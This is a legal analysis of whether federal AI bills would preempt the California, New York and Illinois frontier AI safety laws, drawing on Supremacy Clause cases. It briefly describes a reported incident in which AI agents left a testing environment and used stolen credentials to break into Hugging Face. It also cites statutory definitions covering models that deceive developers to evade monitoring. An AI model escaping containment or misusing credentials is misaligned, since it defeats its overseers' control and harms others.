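# Federal Preemption of State Frontier AI Safety Laws: What Supremacy Clause Case Law Predicts

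## The state laws, the federal bills and the question of which prevails

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress and the state legislatures can often regulate the same company for the same conduct, and the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution determines which law prevails when they conflict. It makes the Constitution, "the Laws of the United States which shall be made in Pursuance thereof" and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and it binds state judges to them, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding". A valid federal law therefore prevails over a conflicting state law, even if the state law was passed later.

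The Supremacy Clause contains no test for when federal law displaces state law, so courts have developed tests case by case. They recognize three kinds of preemption. A hypothetical federal statute on bicycle helmets can illustrate all three.

- Express preemption is displacement because a federal statute says in words which state laws it bars. The helmet statute might include a sentence forbidding states to set their own standards for chin straps.
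- Conflict preemption is displacement because state and federal law clash, either because a company cannot obey both at once (impossibility) or because it can, but the state law frustrates what Congress set out to do (obstacle). If the federal statute requires reflective straps and a state bans them, no maker can comply with both. If Congress deliberately gave makers a choice of two buckles and a state bans one, makers can still obey both laws, but the choice is gone.
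- Field preemption is displacement of all state law in a subject, even law that agrees with federal law, because Congress took over the whole subject. If a federal office licensed every helmet design and inspected every factory, a court might strike down even a state law that copied the federal one word for word.

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Congress is considering bills that would displace those laws in whole or in part.

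### What a frontier model is, and why states regulate its developers

The three state laws all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

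Computing power is a stand-in for capability, and the number of models above the threshold will grow as computing gets cheaper. The law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* said that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold when Illinois acted in mid-2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's statute accounts for this by directing the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year.

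The legislatures' stated concern is catastrophic risk. All three laws define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

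California's legislature also gave a more modest reason. According to the findings in its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The state therefore made the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier and much more demanding California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary rules by the think tank CSIS, finds that across the country, bills that mirror what companies already do have become law, while more demanding ones have not.

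States also acted because Congress had not. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. Events in the summer of 2026 strengthened the case for some kind of rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) summarizes a September letter to Congress in which 26 state attorneys general from both parties cited a July incident. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had left a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a repository of open-source models.

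The main argument against state laws is that companies could face fifty different sets of duties for a product they build once and sell everywhere. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June 2026 that President Trump has called this too risky in a race with China. The argument has some force for AI law in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on subjects from chatbots to hiring. It is weaker for the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. The think tank AEI is generally wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

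### What the three laws require

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers and gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so descriptions of RAISE written before then often concern superseded text. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

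Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state frontier AI safety law and the first to require outside audits. Of the three laws, only California's is in force as of December 2026.

The table follows the statutory texts. For California, it uses the chaptered bill and the fuller archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York, it uses the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and for Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large" developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

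| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
| Published safety framework | Large developers must write, publish and follow one, review it yearly and publish material changes within 30 days | The same, with a description "in detail" | The same, from January 1, 2028 |
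| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery to the Office of Emergency Services | Report within 72 hours of determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one occurred, to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
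| Independent audit | No duty | No duty | Yearly for large developers, from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later |
| Whistleblower protection | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers | No provision | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
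| Enforcer | Attorney general; employees may sue over retaliation | Attorney general; the new office for ownership filings | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for ownership filings |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except framework and audits |

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months by default. The million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller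 company that trains a frontier model has reporting duties in all three states but does not face those fines for ignoring them.

All three laws center on the framework, in which a company sets its own risk thresholds and mitigations. The state does not dictate what level of risk is acceptable or which tests to run. The framework covers ten listed topics, ranging from the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) to incident response. The company publishes it, and a large developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable for a penalty. None of the three laws lets a state official block a release because a model is too dangerous. The closest thing to a licence is a filing rule in New York and Illinois that bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its principal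 owners. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, and missing the filing costs $1,000 a day.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, but only if it reaches the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk. The only kind of incident that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attorneys general describe a break-in at Hugging Face with stolen credentials and mention no injuries. On those facts, probably none of the three laws would have required a report.

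A developer with users in all three states can run a single reporting process on the shortest deadline, because a company that reports within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief will also meet California's 15-day limit. The developer still has to file with different agencies.

The state laws differ mainly on audits. According to CSIS, the first version of RAISE required third-party evaluations, but the requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. A similar requirement was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. On this point, both laws now require only that developers disclose how they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept an audit requirement but limited its scope. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency section, describes material deviations and assesses internal controls, but does not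 certify that the model is safe. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or about a violation of the Act. California courts may award attorney's fees to employees who win. Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect reports of violations.

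All three legislatures expected a federal law and wrote their own laws to accommodate one. California and New York each let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, satisfies the state's incident-reporting rule, although New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets a designated federal standard satisfy the whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits. The states chose to make these accommodations, whereas preemption does not require their consent. SB 53 states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, but this clause changes little because the Supremacy Clause would produce the same result without it.

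### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI. It came closest to displacing state AI laws in the summer of 2025, with a proposed ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. Negotiators cut it to five years, and then in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Since then the proposals have multiplied:

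- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would create federal versions of many of the state duties and bar state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years.
- The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of frontier developers and stop states from imposing new duties of the kinds it covers; the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what it is aimed at.
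- Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a broader attempt at a national AI framework.
- The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 call for a light-touch federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.
- The 26 attorneys general want the reverse on that last point: a substantive federal statute that keeps the states' ability to oversee the industry.

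None of these is close to enactment. Within days, key members of both parties met the Obernolte–Trahan draft with what AP called "withering criticism." The administration has tried to restrain the states by executive order, threatening lawsuits and the loss of federal funds. As of June 2026, AP had found no sign that it had carried out either threat.

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers lapses with it. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and goes through committee again. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 elections and will control the committees and the floor. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks a federal standard could result.

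Any such standard needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto will push a Congress that wants heavy regulation toward something lighter. That is plausible, but the two sides could also fail to agree, which would leave the state laws in place. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had grown more willing to regulate AI development but that legislation might take time.

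Timing could also affect the result. Illinois's framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, so a federal law passed in 2027 might displace them before any company has to comply. California's duties will have been in force for a year or more by then.

### The order of inquiry

There is no final federal text yet to compare with the state laws, but we can still work out which features of a federal law would displace which state duties. We can do this by taking the questions in order, since the answer to each affects the next.

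1. Is there a valid federal law at all? An act of Congress can displace state law, and so can an agency rule made under power that Congress delegated. A bill that never passed cannot. Without a valid federal law, the inquiry ends here.
2. Does that law say which state laws it bars or preserves? If it does, most of the work lies in reading those words closely.
3. Do the state and federal duties conflict? A company may be unable to obey both, or it may be able to obey both while the state duty defeats what Congress was trying to achieve.
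4. Has Congress taken over the whole field? This matters most for state duties that match the federal ones, because they would survive a test for conflict.
5. Can the definitions carry the weight that the first four answers put on them? A clause that bars state regulation of "AI model development" displaces more or less depending on whether publishing a safety framework, or reporting an incident after release, counts as regulating development.
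6. What general law remains? Fraud statutes, consumer protection law and the ordinary law of negligence apply to AI developers as they do to everyone else, and a federal statute aimed at AI-specific rules may leave them standing.

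## What the Marshall Court decided about colliding state and federal laws

Judges decide which state laws must yield to federal ones because the Constitution's framers declined to give Congress that power. Nelson and Roosevelt's *The Supremacy Clause* traces the Clause to a May 1787 proposal to let Congress veto any state law it considered contrary to the Constitution or a treaty. James Madison and Charles Pinckney wanted the veto to cover every state law that Congress thought "improper". The Philadelphia Convention voted down both versions and approved a forerunner of the Supremacy Clause instead.

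Under John Marshall, chief justice from 1801 to 1835, the Supreme Court began to work out how judges should recognize a conflict between state and federal law. Its main cases concerned a bank, a steamboat and a dam. Lawyers still rely on these cases, although Marshall never used the word "preemption" in them.

### A state tax on a federal bank

Congress chartered the second Bank of the United States in 1816. Two years later Maryland taxed banks that operated in the state without a charter from its legislature. These banks had to print their notes on stamped paper bought from the state or pay $15,000 a year. The federal bank's Baltimore branch issued notes without doing either, and Maryland sued its cashier, James McCulloch.

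In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court first had to decide whether Congress could charter a bank, since the Constitution gives it no express power to do so. Chief Justice Marshall held that Congress may choose suitable means of carrying out its listed powers, and that a bank was one such means. The Court then considered Maryland's tax on the bank and held unanimously that states have no power to "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the operation of valid federal laws. Marshall reasoned that a state that could tax the bank could also tax the mail, the mint and the papers of the customs house, "to an excess which would defeat all the ends of government".

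The bank could have obeyed both governments by paying Maryland's tax and staying open, but the Court struck down the tax because such taxes could harm a federal program. Obstacle preemption rests on similar reasoning. In *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941), an immigrant registration case, the Court asked whether a state law was an "obstacle" to achieving the "full purposes and objectives" of Congress. Later courts have repeated that formula.

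*McCulloch* only partly resembles a dispute over a state AI safety law. Maryland was taxing an institution that the federal government had created to do federal work, and lawyers now usually handle such disputes under a separate doctrine, intergovernmental immunity. A frontier developer is a private company, and a state law that burdens it does not burden a federal operation merely because Congress also regulates the company. *McCulloch* would apply much more directly if a state tried to tax or supervise a federal office that tests AI models.

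The Supreme Court did not extend its ruling to taxes on the bank's land or on Maryland citizens' shares in the bank, so long as the state taxed similar property in the same way.

### The steamboat monopoly and the federal licence

New York gave Robert Livingston and Robert Fulton the exclusive right to run steamboats on all the state's waters. An 1808 act let them extend the grant to as long as thirty years, and anyone who brought in a steamboat without their permission forfeited the boat. Neighboring states retaliated, as Daniel Webster told the Supreme Court when he argued against the monopoly in *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824). Connecticut had closed its waters to any steamboat that carried the monopoly's license, and New Jersey let its citizens recover damages and treble costs from anyone who enforced the monopoly against them.

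Aaron Ogden had acquired the partners' rights on the route between Elizabethtown, New Jersey, and New York City. Thomas Gibbons ran two steamboats, the Stoudinger and the Bellona, on the same route without permission from the monopoly's holders. But he had federal licences for both boats under a 1793 act of Congress on vessels in the "coasting trade", meaning trade between American ports. Ogden won an injunction in the New York courts, and Gibbons appealed.

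Marshall began with Congress's power, because the licence could prevail only if Congress had authority to grant it. He held that commerce includes navigation, rejecting the argument by Ogden's lawyers that it meant only buying and selling. Commerce, he wrote, is "something more: it is intercourse". He pointed out that Congress had regulated shipping from the start with general consent, and that the Constitution's ban on Congress favoring one state's ports over another's would be pointless if Congress had no power over shipping. He read commerce "among the several States" as commerce that concerns more than one of them. Congress could therefore regulate a boat that crossed the state line into New York's waters, but not trade that stayed wholly within one state and had no effect on the others.

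Ogden's side also argued that two governments acting within their proper powers meet "like equal opposing powers", so that neither law defeats the other. Marshall replied that the framers had foreseen such conflicts and made federal law supreme to resolve them. The Supreme Court held that a state law that interferes with a valid act of Congress "must yield", even if the state had the power to legislate on the subject.

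That left the 1793 act itself, which nowhere said in terms that states had to admit licensed vessels. Marshall derived the right to enter as follows:

1. The act's first section entitled licensed vessels to "the privileges of ships or vessels employed in the coasting trade". Privileges in a trade are worthless to a vessel that may not carry on the trade, so the act had to include permission to carry it on.
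2. The act also prescribed the wording of the licence, which authorized the Bellona "to be employed in carrying on the coasting trade" for one year. Marshall took "license" in its ordinary sense of permission and treated the words as Congress's own, not the issuing officer's.
3. According to the later New York case *North River Steam Boat Co. v. Livingston*, the state's chancery court had ruled that the licence gave a vessel an American character and left the monopoly's rights untouched. Marshall rejected this because a vessel acquired its American character at an earlier stage, when its owner enrolled it.
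4. Congress had made the rules for licensed vessels without regard to how they moved. Marshall said that it had left that subject "entirely to individual discretion". A later act also provided for licensing certain steamboats owned by resident foreigners, which showed that Congress counted steamboats among the vessels it licensed.

New York's ban on steamboats not licensed under its monopoly came into "direct collision" with the federal licensing act. The Court voided the state laws only to the extent that they kept federally licensed vessels out of New York's waters.

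New York prohibited something that federal law permitted. Gibbons could have obeyed both governments by switching to sails, which New York allowed, so this was not a case of impossibility. Part of the federal permission came from what Congress had chosen not to regulate, like the choice of buckles in the helmet example.

Norman Williams (2004), in *Gibbons*, calls Marshall's reading of the act "quite a stretch". He argues that Congress did not intend in 1793 to displace state regulation of interstate navigation or to make states open their waters to every licensed vessel, and that lawyers of the time said so. One was Justice William Johnson, who agreed that Gibbons should win but wrote separately. Johnson compared the licence to an exemption. It spared American coasting vessels certain duties and formalities but did not create the right to sail between states. A vessel with an ordinary register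 could carry on the same trade without a licence.

### Whether the states keep any power over interstate commerce

Johnson would have decided the case on much broader grounds. He thought the Constitution gave Congress exclusive power over interstate commerce, so New York's monopoly would be void even if Congress repealed the licensing act.

Marshall did not decide whether Congress's power to regulate commerce is exclusive. Gibbons's lawyers argued that a power to regulate a subject covers the parts the regulator leaves alone as well as the parts it changes, and so excludes anyone else. Marshall saw "great force in this argument" and was "not satisfied that it has been refuted", but he set the question aside because Congress had already used its power. The reporter's headnote describes the power as exclusive, so readers who rely on it will mistake that for Marshall's holding.

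In *Sturges v. Crowninshield* (1819), Chief Justice Marshall held that Congress's constitutional power to make uniform bankruptcy laws did not by itself stop states from passing their own. Only a conflicting act of Congress would do that, and no federal bankruptcy statute was then in force. New York's insolvency law still failed in that case because it released a debtor from a contract made before the law passed. On the reasoning in *Sturges*, Congress's unused power to regulate AI companies does not displace state AI laws.

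The rule for commerce was less simple than the rule for bankruptcy. According to the Forum of Federations, the Court concluded in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1851) that Congress has exclusive power over commercial matters that by their nature demand uniform regulation, and shares power with the states over the rest. That rule grew into the dormant Commerce Clause, which can invalidate a state law even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A developer could use it to argue that frontier AI needs a single national rule, but that constitutional claim is separate from preemption, which requires a federal law.

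Williams thinks Marshall had the votes to adopt the exclusive reading in 1824 but held back for political reasons. Resting the case on a statute let him explain Congress's powers at length when opponents in Congress took a narrow view of them. It also let him present the defeat of New York's law as Congress's choice, which exposed the Court to less retaliation. Other scholars have suggested that Marshall lacked a majority or was unsure of the doctrine's limits. Williams's explanation fits the circumstances, but the evidence is indirect, and Williams acknowledges that Marshall never said in the opinion that he wanted to use the case to explain Congress's powers.

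When a ruling rests on a statute, Congress can also override it by passing a new law. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that Congress occasionally does this with the Court's preemption decisions.

The passage of *Gibbons* that matters most for state safety laws discusses inspection, quarantine and health laws. Ogden's lawyers argued that because these laws considerably affect commerce, they showed that states could regulate it. Marshall answered that the laws did not come from a power to regulate commerce. They were part of an "immense mass of legislation" that the states had never surrendered. Inspection laws, for example, improve goods before they enter interstate trade. Congress had also ordered federal officers to help enforce state quarantine rules.

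Marshall said in the same passage that Congress may control these laws so far as the regulation of commerce requires. Johnson was more optimistic that the two kinds of law could coexist. He wrote that the same bale of goods may be both an article of commerce and a carrier of disease, and that both governments may punish a man who robs the mail and steals the horse that carries it.

### A licensed sloop and a state-authorized dam

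The Court considered the coasting licence again five years later. In 1822 Delaware's legislature authorized a company to dam Black Bird Creek, a tidal stream running through marshland to the Delaware River. The owners of the Sally, a sloop licensed and enrolled under federal law, broke through the dam. The company sued them for trespass, claiming $20,000, and won in the Delaware courts.

The boat's owners seemed to have a strong case under the reasoning in *Gibbons*. Their lawyer, Coxe, argued that the dam unlawfully obstructed the Sally's use of her licence and cited *Gibbons* as conclusive. He added that if Delaware could not exclude particular vessels from its navigable streams, it could not close the streams altogether. William Wirt, who had argued for Gibbons in 1824, now appeared for the dam company. He called the creek one of those "sluggish reptile streams" that spread disease, and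 said that no act of Congress prevented it from being drained.

The company won again in the Supreme Court in *Willson v. Black Bird Creek Marsh Company* (1829). Marshall noted that keeping water out of the marsh would raise the value of nearby land and probably improve the residents' health. Delaware could pursue those aims unless it conflicted with the Constitution or a federal law. Marshall would have had little difficulty in holding a conflicting state law void if Congress had passed an act meant to control state legislation over small tidal creeks, but "congress has passed no such act." He also found the dam consistent with the commerce power "in its dormant state". He mentioned neither the Sally's licence nor *Gibbons*.

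One way lawyers have tried to reconcile the two decisions is to argue from the pleadings that the Court never ruled on the licence. The boat's owners had claimed in their defence in Delaware that the creek was a public right of way, and Marshall said that the challenge rested entirely on the commerce power. But Coxe did argue the licence, and Marshall denied in his closing sentence that the dam conflicted with "any law passed on the subject". The pleadings may explain why he did not discuss the licence, but that denial makes it hard to say that he left the matter open.

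Delaware's concern with health is another possible explanation, since Marshall had placed health laws among the states' own powers. This cannot be enough by itself, because he had said in *Gibbons* that the source of a state's power makes no difference once its law collides with an act of Congress. But a health purpose might make a judge slower to find a collision, and Marshall did mention the residents' health before concluding that there was none.

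The better legal distinction is between what the two states did. New York admitted some vessels and excluded others because they used steam, although Congress had licensed both, while Delaware blocked a waterway to everyone. The 1793 act governed which vessels could take part in the coasting trade and on what terms, and permission to take part did not guarantee that every creek would stay open. This reading makes both results defensible, but it requires a narrower view of the licence than the *Gibbons* decree, which gave licensed vessels "full authority" to "navigate the waters of the United States".

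Some scholars see *Willson* as a retreat from *Gibbons*. Williams writes that Marshall cast doubt on his own earlier interpretation, and Collins (2016), in *Willson v. Black-Bird Creek Marsh Co., 25 U.S. 245 (1829)*, concludes that the two decisions are inconsistent. The locations may also have mattered, since *Gibbons* involved the approach to New York City and *Willson* involved a marsh. Marshall limited his ruling to "all the circumstances of the case" and did not say which of them was decisive.

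The important difference for prediction is how specifically Marshall described what Congress had done. In 1824 he inferred a right to use steam from an act that did not mention steam, but in 1829 he looked for an act aimed at small tidal creeks and found none. A judge applying the 1829 approach to Gibbons's boats could have said that Congress had passed no act about steamboat monopolies.

### When state laws that agreed with federal law became vulnerable

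Under Marshall's test, a state law is invalid if it interferes with a federal law or is contrary to it. A state law that merely repeats a federal duty does neither, so a court would need a different reason to invalidate it.

Johnson had suggested in passing that even if states normally share power over commerce, their power ends so far as Congress has "taken the subject under their immediate superintendence". The Court did not develop this idea into a working doctrine until the early twentieth century. Wiki Law School's entry on the Supremacy Clause connects the change with "dual federalism", the view that the federal government and the states occupy largely separate zones of authority. If the zones do not overlap, a subject that Congress takes up moves into the federal zone, and state laws on it lose their legal basis, whatever their content.

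South Carolina penalized railroads that were slow to settle claims for lost or damaged freight. Congress had by then passed its own rules on railroads' liability for interstate shipments, and the state's defenders could say that the penalty helped shippers collect what federal law already gave them. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Charleston & Western Carolina Ry. Co. v. Varnville Co.* (1915). According to the syllabus, once Congress has taken a particular subject in hand, "coincidence of a state statute is as ineffective as opposition".

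This was an early and severe form of field preemption, because the Court did not need to find that Congress wanted to exclude the states. By the New Deal, the Court had accepted that both governments could regulate the same activity, and it made preemption depend on what Congress intended. The modern field cases all come after that change, so a lawyer who quotes the sentence from *Varnville* today still has to show that Congress meant to take over the subject.

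The difference between Marshall's test and *Varnville* matters a great deal for the frontier laws, because the leading federal drafts would create duties much like the states' own. The closer a state duty comes to the federal one, the safer it is from preemption under Marshall's test, but similarity doesn't protect it under *Varnville*.

### Whether the Supremacy Clause is the source of preemption

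Stephen Gardbaum argues in *Congress's Power to Preempt the States* (2005) that courts have confused preemption with supremacy. In his account, supremacy means that federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, while preemption takes away a state's power to legislate, so that even a state law that doesn't conflict with federal law is invalid. Supremacy follows automatically from the Supremacy Clause, but Congress can choose whether to preempt, and Gardbaum traces that power to the Necessary and Proper Clause, which also supported the bank in *McCulloch*.

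Gardbaum concludes from this that Congress can preempt state law only by saying so, and that "there should be no such thing as implied preemption". One argument for this limit is that the states' main protection against federal power is their influence in Congress, an idea known as political safeguards. That protection works poorly if members can vote for a bill without knowing that a court will later find a ban on state laws in it.

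Under this theory, *Gibbons* mostly remains good law because it involved a conflict between a federal right and a state prohibition, but *Varnville* does not. The theory also implies that a federal frontier AI statute without an express preemption clause would displace only the state duties that conflicted with it.

Courts have not accepted the limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) lists implied preemption as one of the two general ways in which federal law displaces state law. It is also not obvious in principle why Congress could never exclude the states by implication, since statutes convey some of their rules that way and Marshall found the right to navigate that way. Gardbaum would have to answer that excluding the states is special enough to need a clear vote.

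Caleb Nelson accepts that statutes can preempt by implication but would narrow what counts as a conflict. In his individual essay in Nelson and Roosevelt, he compares the Supremacy Clause with the old rules on repeal. When a legislature passes two statutes at different times, courts normally apply both, choosing the later one only if the two contradict each other. Nelson argues that the Clause keeps this test for contradiction but makes federal law prevail whichever came first. In his view, a judge should set state law aside only when following it would mean disregarding a valid federal directive.

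This test is broader than the impossibility test. Gibbons could have obeyed both laws by using sails, but a judge could not both enforce Ogden's monopoly and recognize a federal right to enter New York by steamboat. It is narrower than the formula in *Hines*, because a state law can get in the way of a federal purpose without contradicting any federal rule. Nelson gives the example of a federal tax exemption meant to attract multinational companies. A state that taxes those companies makes the exemption less effective, but no one should assume that Congress has forbidden the state's general tax laws. Similarly, when Congress removes federal regulations to let a market work freely, it does not necessarily forbid the states to regulate. On that view, the light touch of a federal AI law like the one the White House recommends would not by itself displace stricter state laws.

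The argument has had some success in the courts. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects the *Hines* formula altogether. He asks instead whether state law is in "logical contradiction" to federal law, a test that a 2024 concurring opinion in the Texas Supreme Court traces to Nelson's research. Other justices have kept the formula but repeated Justice Anthony Kennedy's 1992 statement that a party relying on it must meet a high threshold.

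Nelson's reading of the Clause can also help the party that wants preemption. The Clause's closing words, "any Thing in the Constitution or Laws of any State to the Contrary notwithstanding", resemble a formula that legislatures used to tell judges that a new statute overrode earlier ones. Thomas, in a passage from *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) quoted by the Cato Institute, treats them as a sign that federal law impliedly repeals conflicting state law. If that is right, judges should not strain to read a federal statute narrowly to save a state one. That is hard to reconcile with the presumption against preemption, the rule that Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless it clearly intends to.

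Ohlendorf (2013), in *Textualism and Obstacle Preemption*, replies that judges who follow the text closely should still accept the results of most obstacle cases. The argument relies on "scalar implicature", the linguistic term for what speakers imply by choosing a weaker statement over a stronger one. Someone who says that some of the guests have left normally implies that others have stayed. Similarly, a statute that requires one safety test may imply that makers need not perform three. But a legislature may also stop at one test because its members could not agree on more, and then the statute implies nothing about what states may require. Judges have to use context to decide which explanation applies, and those who distrust inquiries into purpose will not always agree on what the context shows.

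### A modern safety statute beside the old cases

California, New York and Illinois cannot defend their laws against a conflicting federal statute simply by calling them safety laws. Marshall counted health and quarantine laws among the powers states keep, but said Congress could override them where necessary to regulate commerce. He also described inspection as happening before goods enter interstate trade. That boundary would give states little protection today, because modern courts allow Congress to regulate production as well as sale.

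*Gibbons* also suggests that federal law can displace part of a state statute and leave the rest in force. New York's laws lost their effect only against licensed vessels. Each of the three frontier laws imposes several duties, so a federal law could displace one without displacing the others.

The old navigation cases are less useful for comparing the duties that state laws impose. Both states in those cases kept boats out, whereas most of the frontier laws require a company to publish or report something, which a developer can do without giving up a federal permission to release a model. The closest parallel to the steamboat monopoly is the rule in New York and Illinois that bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current ownership statement. Even there, Congress would first have to grant something like Gibbons's licence, and whether federal clearance of a model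 would count depends on its wording.

None of the three Marshall cases involved an express preemption clause, a savings clause (a provision that preserves named kinds of state law) or a federal agency rule, and none required Marshall to compare two reporting deadlines or two definitions of the same incident. Judges will start with any preemption or savings clause in a federal statute. If there is none, both sides can cite *Gibbons* (1824) and *Willson* (1829). For example, if Congress required safety frameworks but didn't mention outside audits, a developer challenging Illinois's audit rule could argue from *Gibbons* that Congress had left audits to the company's discretion. Illinois could answer from *Willson* that Congress had passed no act on audits.

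## Step one: find a federal law that can displace state law

Each of Marshall's cases began with an act of Congress, and the parties argued over what it covered. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, so here the search for a federal law has to come first. Since 2025 the executive branch has tried to restrain the states without a statute, using an executive order, a team of litigators, an inquiry at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). None of these displaces SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 today, and most could not do so even if fully carried out.

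### What counts as federal law

Agency regulations can displace state law if Congress gave the agency power to make them. In *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan Association v. de la Cuesta* (1982), a federal board's regulation let savings and loans demand full repayment of a mortgage when the borrower sold the house. California restricted that practice, but the Supreme Court held that the regulation prevailed because federal regulations have "no less pre-emptive effect than federal statutes."

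An agency could therefore displace the frontier laws without new legislation, but only if an existing statute gave it the power. The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had told states to use its method of calculating depreciation on telephone equipment, even when they set rates for local calls. It argued that the states' own methods would frustrate its policy of encouraging competition. The Court rejected this argument because the Communications Act denied the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state. It held that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to preempt state law, "unless and until Congress confers power upon it".

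The agency's action must also be legally binding. More than 500 patients sued the drug company Merck for failing to warn them that Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, could lead to broken thigh bones. Merck replied that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have rejected a stronger warning. In *Merck Sharp & Dohme v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court held that only FDA action with the force of law could support that defense, so an official's informal opinion would not be enough. The Court's examples of such action included a regulation made after public notice and comment, and a formal rejection of a proposed warning.

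The priorities of federal prosecutors do not count as law either. Kansas convicted three unauthorized workers of fraud or identity theft for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax-withholding forms. The workers argued that the state was interfering with federal officials' choices about whom to prosecute. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers".

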